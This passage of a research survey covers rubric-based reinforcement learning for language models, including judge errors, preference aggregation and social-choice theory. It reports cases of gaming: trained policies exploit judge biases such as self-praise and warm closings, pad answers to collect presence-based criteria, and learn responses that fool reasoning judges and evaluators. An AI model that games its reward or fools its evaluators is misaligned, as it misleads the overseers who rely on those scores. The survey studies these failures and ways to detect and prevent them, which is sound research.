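The team collected 53,447 cases of wrong credit and had GPT-5.4 explain each one. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some, such as a reply that lists the warning signs but doesn't say when to seek care. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the response only implied as stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one, such as "poor circulation" where the criterion asked for blood pooling in the lowered foot. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these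 errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Better wording might prevent some of these errors. RubricHub's generator is instructed to test one thing per criterion, yet criteria with several parts caused the largest group of errors.

The panel is not a perfect reference either. Compared with about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science, the panel's unanimous verdicts had an average F1 score of about 80 out of 100, as did the strong judge's. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel isn't clearly right, so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes, though the evidence against the weak judge is firmer.

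### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the original model on 500 prompts. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%) the panel preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't.

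The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But even the science policy trained with the strong judge, the best of the four, won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its original model.

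These judges had no criteria for the individual prompts, but their instructions named the five dimensions and told them to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller margin.

The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims without adjusting for length. A response with one or two minor errors gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was no larger (−0.01). The trained policy probably made more errors mainly because it made more claims. Patients may disagree about whether a fuller answer is worth the extra reading, but few would want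 the added errors.

### Criteria for presence and absence

Even accurate judging with a detailed rubric can reward such answers, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to the kinds of criteria used. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented requirement. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts and classified 90.2% of the weight as presence-based and 8.6% as absence-based.

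| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, lists and topics are present | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers are present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and layout features are present | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Specified faults are absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

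A rubric writer can list the facts a good reply should contain, but not every way a reply could mislead, ramble or overstate, so the reward favors adding material. If an extra sentence has a 10% chance of earning a 10-point criterion and a 10% chance of losing a 5-point one, adding it gains half a point on average. The effect is clearest with disclaimers. The trained policy met the disclaimer criteria more than twice as often, but the rubric-free judges rated its answers as slightly less safe.

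Shan and Shao present this imbalance as the cause of the long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues are more cautious because their evidence is correlational. Among responses to the same prompt, length correlated with meeting presence-based criteria (0.53) but not with meeting absence-based ones. They didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each setup only once. The judges on both sides of the comparison were language models, so patients or doctors might have ranked the answers differently.

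The same trained policy declined less on HealthBench prompts. Its overall rating fell by 0.24 points, and rubric-free judges preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where they didn't tie. The paper links the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which by weight are absence-based. But those criteria can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings, because neither the policy's training nor the rubric-free judges used them. Length is a more likely reason, since responses became only 1.7 times as long on these prompts, compared with 2.8 times on the others.

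Generated rubrics can reward the wrong answer even before they are used in training. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that the accompanying evidence can't answer, so an honest reply has to say so. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", even though a lack of evidence doesn't show that the drug has no effect. A model instructed to exploit the rubric gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest reply scored 36.

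Across 150 such questions, rubrics from eleven generators scored an unsupported answer at least as highly as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. The exact rates are uncertain because they can depend heavily on which model checks the answers. On 45 harder questions, changing only that model moved one generator's rate from 33% to 76%. The attacking model could also read the rubric, which a policy in training can't, so the test measures how exploitable a rubric is rather than how often a policy would learn to exploit it.

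### When exploitation begins

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of a response directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known bias to a judge. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where r_clean is an ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the response has a feature that the biased judge favours. The four features are particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the response itself and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and clean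 rewards, and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature.

Six of the eight policies exploited the bias, after very different amounts of training.

| Dataset and favoured feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
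| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature goes with good answers in the first 60 steps. Let p be the share of good responses (clean score above 0.5) that have the feature, and q the share of the others. Then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

If 10% of good responses and 17% of the others praise themselves, the odds ratio is 0.111/0.205 = 0.54. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy starts exploiting the bonus sooner when the ratio is high. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the run with the highest ratio was only the third to start hacking. Hacking also started sooner with a larger bonus. When the bonus rewarded particular words on HealthBench, hacking started at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at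 step 70 with a bonus of 1.

Once hacking started, the feature usually became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps. The fixed layout spread much more slowly, probably because it was hard for the policy to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with 95–100% for the other features. Two runs showed no hacking: warm closings on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

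Self-praise would not have appeared in a 400-step trial run on either dataset. Yet the policy that learned it on HealthBench ended with a score of 36.1 on that benchmark, below the untrained model's 42.8, while training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4. Such damage can go undetected on general benchmarks. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, but its Arena-Hard score went from 10.3 to 10.5. The model that judges Arena-Hard may reward some of the same features.

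### Stronger judges, and more than one

Mahmoud and colleagues reduced wrong credit the most by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which also cost considerably more. But even a judge that agrees well with a panel can encourage undesirable behavior in the model being trained.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, using five different judges. Changing only the judge moved the HealthBench score between 29.6% and 33.9%. In another test on 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. A 4,000-character limit cut off 97% of its responses, which probably explains much of this result. When the limit was about eight times higher, no trained policy scored below 29.6%.

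Length is at least easy to penalise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty during training cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%.

In tests by Liu, Harrington and colleagues, combining two judges helped only when the method used their disagreements. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge scored 29.6%, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 alone scored 33.8%, and one trained on the average of their ratings scored 30.7%. The score rose to 34.7% when the researchers dropped from each update the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. GPT-4o-mini graded all of these tests, so the differences may partly reflect its biases.

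A better judge does not always stop the hacking either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment that trained a policy with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policy learned responses that fooled both these judges and the more trusted judge used for evaluation. The responses won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard.

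### Knowing when to stop

If quality peaks and then declines, developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, but the training reward doesn't show them when to stop. In the runs with the weak judge, the reward was still at or near its highest point at the end. Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint would reveal the peak, but it would be expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts. Then they compute how probable the same policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

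$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

Each ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token. If a response averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

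In each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel reward at most 0.13% below its best value, compared with 0.45–1.81% below when following the training judge.

The signal can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric from a weak judge, but not that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though rubric-free judges preferred the original model by then. The untrained medical model's panel reward was 0.75 when it could read the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the reward without the criteria above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria, but it couldn't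 guess from the prompt which ones would apply.

A second approach is to analyze the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares responses from early and late checkpoints, guesses what the policy is exploiting, and narrows down when the exploitation began. Without access to the clean reward, it detected all six cases of hacking, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Each run cost about five cents. Simpler monitors that examined fixed checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six cases. The evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

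### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target, and a habit such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit on thousands of prompts. Adding criteria during training changes the target but requires a generator to write them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric as written and leave out a random part of it at each step. With c_j for the verdicts and w_j for the weights, the reward becomes

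$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where m_j is 1 if criterion j stays in and 0 if it drops out. All responses in a group face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

On average, this doesn't change which responses the reward favours. If each criterion drops out with probability f, a response's lead over its group, measured in points before GRPO's scaling, shrinks to 1 − f of its size, and the scaling removes that factor. What dropout adds is noise, with variance

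$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2 d_j^2$$

where d_j is the response's verdict on criterion j minus the group's average. Suppose two responses each lead by 10 points, one through a single criterion and the other through five criteria that contribute 2 points each. With f = 0.5, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 2.2 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers treat this as an intuition for why the method might work, not as an established explanation.

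GPT-4o-mini judged the models' responses during training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the models every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
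| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, all three policies peaked near step 200 and lost 16 to 22 points by step 600. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better model than training to the end with dropout.

The smaller gains may be noise. At 4 billion parameters, 50% dropout seemed to raise the late HealthBench-Hard score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only this setup. The gains of 6 to 7 points on ResearchQA are larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two runs, but they also come from single runs.

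Dropping too many criteria also hurts. When 60% were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter model's late medical score fell to 27.7, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most led to an even lower score of 27.0, perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a copy of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same behaviour. The ankle rubric has three criteria that reward the explanation about gravity. If each is dropped independently with probability 0.5, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations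 of domain and model size. But the largest gain comes from the repeated setup, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

### Repairing criteria before training

Dropout can only select from the criteria a rubric already has. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead look for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the flawed response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without a change.

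In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check that catches the error.

On nine sets of response pairs with a known better response, repaired rubrics identified the better one 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed response. The average rubric for JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the method mostly sharpened existing criteria rather than adding new ones.

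The repaired rubrics also worked better as rewards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests and compared the repaired rubrics with those from four other methods. The repaired rubrics led on 13 of 15 measures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best competitor had a slightly higher plain win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but the repaired rubrics led once the benchmark controlled for length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests that the repaired rubrics relied less on long answers. The evidence about hacking is indirect, though, because the researchers, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, didn't track wrong credit or compare rubric-based with rubric-free preferences during training.

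The method also depends on what the quality judge counts as a defect. The judge is instructed to assess the failure against the task and not to reject valid alternatives. A false claim about Paris counts as a defect because it is wrong for every user. An accurate reply three times longer than a particular user wanted probably would not, so the repair would leave the rubric unchanged.

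## What theory says about one set of criteria for many users

A complete rubric, applied by a judge that makes no mistakes, could still train a policy to write answers that some users don't want. Several theorems are relevant to this limit, but most prove only that a bad case exists, so it is unclear how far they apply to ordinary cases.

### Why any fixed list of criteria can fail

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a language model write criteria for each query before it scores the response. They justify this with a theorem about fixed criteria. Take any finite list of criteria c₁ to c_n, each of which assigns a number to every pair of prompt and response. Then there is some true reward R that no weighted sum of the criteria can predict better than a constant guess:

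$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space of possible rewards. Once each criterion's mean is subtracted, zero correlation corresponds to a right angle. The n criteria span at most n dimensions and the space has more, so at least one direction is at right angles to all of them. R is one such direction.

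Suppose a rubric rewards an explanation for including a formula and for including an analogy, and that all four combinations of the two are equally common among responses. A reader who wants exactly one of the two gets what they want from half the responses with a formula and half of those without. The same is true for the analogy, so neither criterion is correlated with the response's value to this reader, and no weighted sum of them is either. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once could still apply the rule "one but not both", so the theorem applies to adding up points for separate criteria, not to every use of written criteria.

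The theorem also doesn't establish how often such failures happen. Its R is constructed around what the rubric misses, and perhaps nobody values responses that way. Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they write that a fixed rubric's probability of staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. No such probability follows from the theorem, because it doesn't specify how likely different rewards are. Gupta and colleagues themselves present it as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how well those criteria perform in practice.

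The theorem doesn't favour prompt-specific rubrics either. A system that writes a rubric for each prompt and then scores the response also assigns one number to each prompt-response pair, provided it always gives the same output for the same input. If we set n = 1 and take that number as c₁, the theorem gives a true reward that is uncorrelated with this system's score too. Gupta and colleagues offer only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria avoid the problem. In their sketch, the system searches for criteria that correlate with the new reward, which requires some information about that reward.

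### One reward for two travellers

A rubric reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the response y, but not on the user u. Let U_u(x, y) be the value of the response to that user. If two users value the same response differently, r can't equal both values. This causes a problem when the users rank responses differently. It is harmless if one user rates everything twice as high, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which leaves the advantages unchanged.

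For a fixed prompt, a policy that knows the user can give each person their best response. A policy that doesn't know the user has to choose one response for everyone, and it can't do better on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y U_u(y)\big]\ \ge\ \max_y\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[U_u(y)\big]$$

The inequality holds because every user has max_y U_u(y) ≥ U_u(y′) for any response y′. Averaging over users and then choosing the best y′ gives the result. The two sides are equal only if one response is best for every user, as may be true for a question about a safe dose.

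A request for a day in Tokyo probably has no single best answer for all users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents with rewards fitted to each user. In *From Correctness to Preference*, they point out that one person may want a route built around museums and another may want one built around anime. The table adds invented values and a plan that mixes the two to their example.

| Plan | Value to museum fan | Value to anime fan | Average, 50/50 split | Average, 70/30 split |
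|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Anime | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With equal numbers of museum and anime fans, the mixed plan has the highest average value. It is worth 0.6 to everyone, which is 0.4 less than their favourite. Once the majority exceeds 60%, the majority's favourite has a higher average. If 70% are museum fans, for example, the museum plan wins and the anime fans get 0. The average loss falls from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the anime fans are worse off, so the average loss can be small when some users lose everything. A better compromise, worth 0.8 to everyone, would still win at 70/30.

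For a choice between two options, Zhang and colleagues derive the exact gap. If z_u is the probability that user u prefers the first option, the gain from knowing the user is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_u\left|z_u-\tfrac12\right|-\left|\mathbb{E}_u[z_u]-\tfrac12\right|$$

They conclude that the gain is typically positive when preferences differ. But a difference in strength alone isn't enough. If two users prefer the museum plan with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, both terms equal 0.25 and the gain is zero, because both users favor museums. With probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, the users favor different plans, and the gain is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

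### Three ways for users to differ

When users care about different things, shared criteria work best if those things don't conflict. For example, if one traveller needs step-free routes and another needs gluten-free restaurants, a shared rubric can require both, and a plan that includes both will suit either traveller. But the plan will be longer, and each traveller will have to skip details meant for the other.

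Users may also agree on the criteria but weigh them differently. If each user's value is a weighted sum of the same verdicts, averaging over users gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\sum_k w_{u,k}\,c_k\Big]=\sum_k \mathbb{E}_u[w_{u,k}]\,c_k$$

so a shared rubric with average weights computes the average value exactly. Suppose one traveller gives low cost a weight of 0.8 and short journeys 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The average weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so a cheap plan with long journeys beats an expensive plan with short ones, although the second traveller prefers the reverse. A plan that is both cheap and quick would be best for both. The wrong weights therefore do harm only when no available response meets all the criteria.

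*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which relies on a similar structure. The method learns a small set of reward functions that together cover how people's preferences vary, then uses them to build a compact reward model for each person.

The hardest case is a single criterion that some users want met and others want violated. One user may want an agent to ask for confirmation before booking a hotel, while another finds the question a nuisance. No response can satisfy both. If the criterion "asks before acting" has weight +1 for a share p of users and −1 for the rest, its average weight is 2p − 1. With an even split, the average is zero, so asking has no effect on the reward, just as if nobody cared about it. With a 70/30 split, the average is 0.4, and training teaches the policy to ask everyone. Length is a milder case, because users who wanted a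 long answer and users who wanted a short one may both accept a medium-length one.

### Learning one reward from people who disagree

The Tokyo table assumes that the developer knows what each plan is worth to each person. In practice, developers usually see only which of two responses people chose, and they pool the choices. Some rubric methods also depend on pooled choices, for example to filter criteria or improve a meta-rubric.

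*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

The standard way to learn a reward from choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each response a score û and predicts that people choose a over b with probability σ(û(a) − û(b)), where σ is the logistic function. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the scores rank responses by their Borda count, named after an old voting rule:

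$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b)$$

Here A is the set of responses and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to b. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what the theory of voting implies for AI training, give a short proof. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual win rate:

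$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every response a, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

In the Tokyo example with a 50/50 split, each of the three plans wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score even though the mixed plan has the highest average value. With a 70/30 split, the museum plan wins 70% of its comparisons with the other plans, the mixed plan 50% and the anime plan 30%. These win rates would be the same if the mixed plan were worth 0.9 to everyone, well above the museum plan's average of 0.7, because the choices show only which plan each person prefers, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

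The paper's example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. But ignoring how strongly people feel also limits the influence of those with extreme preferences, and the paper warns that catering to them could be dangerous. It also proves that the learned ranking matches average value when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. Random disagreement therefore does little damage, but disagreement that depends on the content, such as when some users prefer museums and others prefer anime, can do much more.

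#### The effect of the other responses

Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour compromises that no group strongly dislikes, and that its critics consider the winners bland. A compromise can win or lose depending on which other responses people compare it with. Suppose the 70/30 comparison also includes a shopping plan worth 0.3 to everyone. The museum plan still wins 70% of its comparisons, and the mixed plan wins 67%. Adding a near-copy of the shopping plan raises the mixed plan's win rate to 75%, which puts it ahead of the museum plan, although nobody's preferences have changed. The survey describes a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-copies in general, and a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This matters in practice because language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer.

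Borda counts also give users a reason to lie about their preferences. If only one shopping plan is included, anime fans could claim to prefer the mixed plan to the anime plan. The mixed plan would then win 77% of its comparisons, and the fans would get a day worth 0.6 to them instead of 0.

#### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and calculate how badly it can serve real ones. Each user values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses a over b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), so a larger β means more reliable choices. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value it achieves, for the population where this ratio is worst. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

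$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

When β is 5, users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.53. Any method will then achieve at most about 39% of the highest possible average in some population.

More reliable choices make the bound worse because mistakes carry information about strength of preference. People often choose the worse of two responses when they barely care, and seldom when they care a lot. If a user never makes mistakes, their choices show which responses they prefer but not how strongly. Standard training on a learned reward has a distortion of at least roughly β, and the worst case can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the policy close to its starting point. Like the theorem in *CARMO*, these results describe worst cases and don't estimate the typical loss.

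#### When no single score fits

Sometimes no score can reproduce the pooled choices. Suppose three users rank plans A, B and C as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever plan scores highest, a majority prefers another.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from pooled preferences that no score can fit. Richer features reduce the first but can increase the second, because they expose more disagreements. In tests on three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The same tradeoff probably applies to shared rubrics, because extra criteria separate responses that used to tie,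 and users may disagree about some of the new distinctions.

Weights fitted to annotators' pooled choices can rank a response above one that every annotator prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that this happens for some populations when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, as rubric scores are. The same weights have to fit every pair of responses, so the pairs with the most influence on the fit can outweigh a pair on which everyone agrees. The theorem allows any numerical features, so it doesn't prove that this can happen when every feature is a yes-or-no verdict. It also doesn't apply to weights set by hand.

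#### Detecting disagreement

Collecting more comparisons from each person can reveal some of what pooled choices hide. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish users who are all indifferent from users who are evenly split, but that two per person can be enough to recover the mix of user types, given some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model that estimates a range of values for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop revealed the hidden context, even though the model was trained without information about it. The researchers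 also scored responses by the low end of their range, which penalises those that people disagree about. With this scoring, a second version of the model favoured a harmful response to a manipulative prompt 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model.

These methods can show that users disagree, and sometimes how many are on each side, but they don't show which side a particular user is on. For example, a developer might know that 70% of travellers prefer museums without knowing whether the traveller asking is one of them.

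### Missing information or the wrong format

Defenders of prompt-specific rubrics can fairly reply that the reward r(x, y) may depend on anything in the prompt, so a family that says it loves anime can get criteria to match, as the Lisbon family could for its seven-year-old. The problem was that the reward lacked information about the user, not that it used a rubric. In Shan and Shao's notation, adding a user profile u would only change P(R | x) to P(R | x, u), and the formula for the score would stay the same.

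The averaging inequality supports this reply. If s is what the prompt reveals about the user, then

$$\max_y \mathbb{E}_u[U_u(y)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}_u[U_u(y)\mid s]\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y U_u(y)\big]$$

Suppose that 30% of travellers are anime fans and half of them mention it in the prompt. The 15% of travellers who mention it can get the anime plan, and everyone else gets the museum plan. The average value rises from 0.70 to 0.85, out of a possible 1. The anime fans who didn't mention their interest still get 0.

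When users state their wishes, a rubric's author can account for all three kinds of difference, including opposite signs, for example by rewarding clarifying questions for one user and penalising them for another. Unstated wishes are harder to handle. Chen and colleagues report that 39.4% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, cover things that users expect but never say. Experts wrote those criteria, so a rubric's author can evidently fill in much of what a prompt leaves out, provided that most users expect the same thing. But a bare request for a one-day Tokyo itinerary doesn't reveal whether the traveller prefers museums or anime. The system could ask, but some users don't want clarifying questions.

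Other wishes are hard to put into words. Halpern and colleagues observe that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it, because their judgments rely on tacit knowledge and subtle tradeoffs. A traveller might reject several itineraries as "too touristy" without being able to say what would make one acceptable, so a longer prompt wouldn't help.

Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person compared the same pairs many times, their choices would reveal how much they value each response relative to the others. The limits on pooled data therefore come largely from combining many people's choices and collecting only a few from each. But few users will make enough comparisons to show this. Even if they did, a person or a model would have to put the pattern into words before a rubric could use it, so the rubric format is itself an obstacle when neither can.

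## Benchmarks of preferences that differ between users

The averaging argument shows that one shared reward must fail some users when they rank responses differently, but not how well an evaluator can predict a person's preference without knowing anything about them. To measure this, researchers test evaluators on pairs of responses in which one suits a particular user better. Accuracy near 50% would mean that shared criteria are useless for these choices, and accuracy near 100% would mean that they are enough.

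### Criteria from the asker's own words

The largest of these tests takes its criteria from *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), a dataset built from posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Each post has a title that asks a question and a longer description of the asker's situation and what they want to know. The answering model is given the title but not the description. A second model turns the description into about five criteria, and a judge scores the answer on each one.

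Salemi and Zamani removed questions that have the same factual answer for everyone. Annotators then checked the criteria for 100 questions against the descriptions and rated them 4.9 out of 5. The table gives average scores, out of 1, for three models that received different information about the asker.

| Information besides the question | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
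| None | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.468 |
| Posts by a random user | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.374 |
| Earlier posts by the asker | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| The asker's posts and predicted criteria | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

Giving GPT-4o-mini the asker's past posts barely helped on its own. The posts helped much more when a separate model, the planner, first used them to predict what the asker would want covered. The planner was trained on thousands of other people's criteria, so it may partly have learned what anyone with such a question wants. But scores also rose as the planner received more of the asker's own posts, so those posts contributed too.

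These criteria are personal in that they come from one person's words, but many describe that person's circumstances rather than a lasting taste. A prompt-specific rubric could cover those circumstances if the prompt mentioned them.

### Predicting the preferred response without knowing the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two responses to each of the 2,830 test questions from LaMP-QA, which all come from different users. Gemini-3-Flash wrote each response in at most 100 words, given some of the asker's earlier posts. Its instructions listed the asker's criteria as things to address in the preferred response and things to avoid in the rejected one.

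Five annotators split the pairs and rated every response from 1 to 5. Ma and colleagues had the unsatisfactory responses rewritten, affecting 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table shows the range of average ratings across the benchmark's three topics.

| Quality | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
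| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Meeting the asker's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

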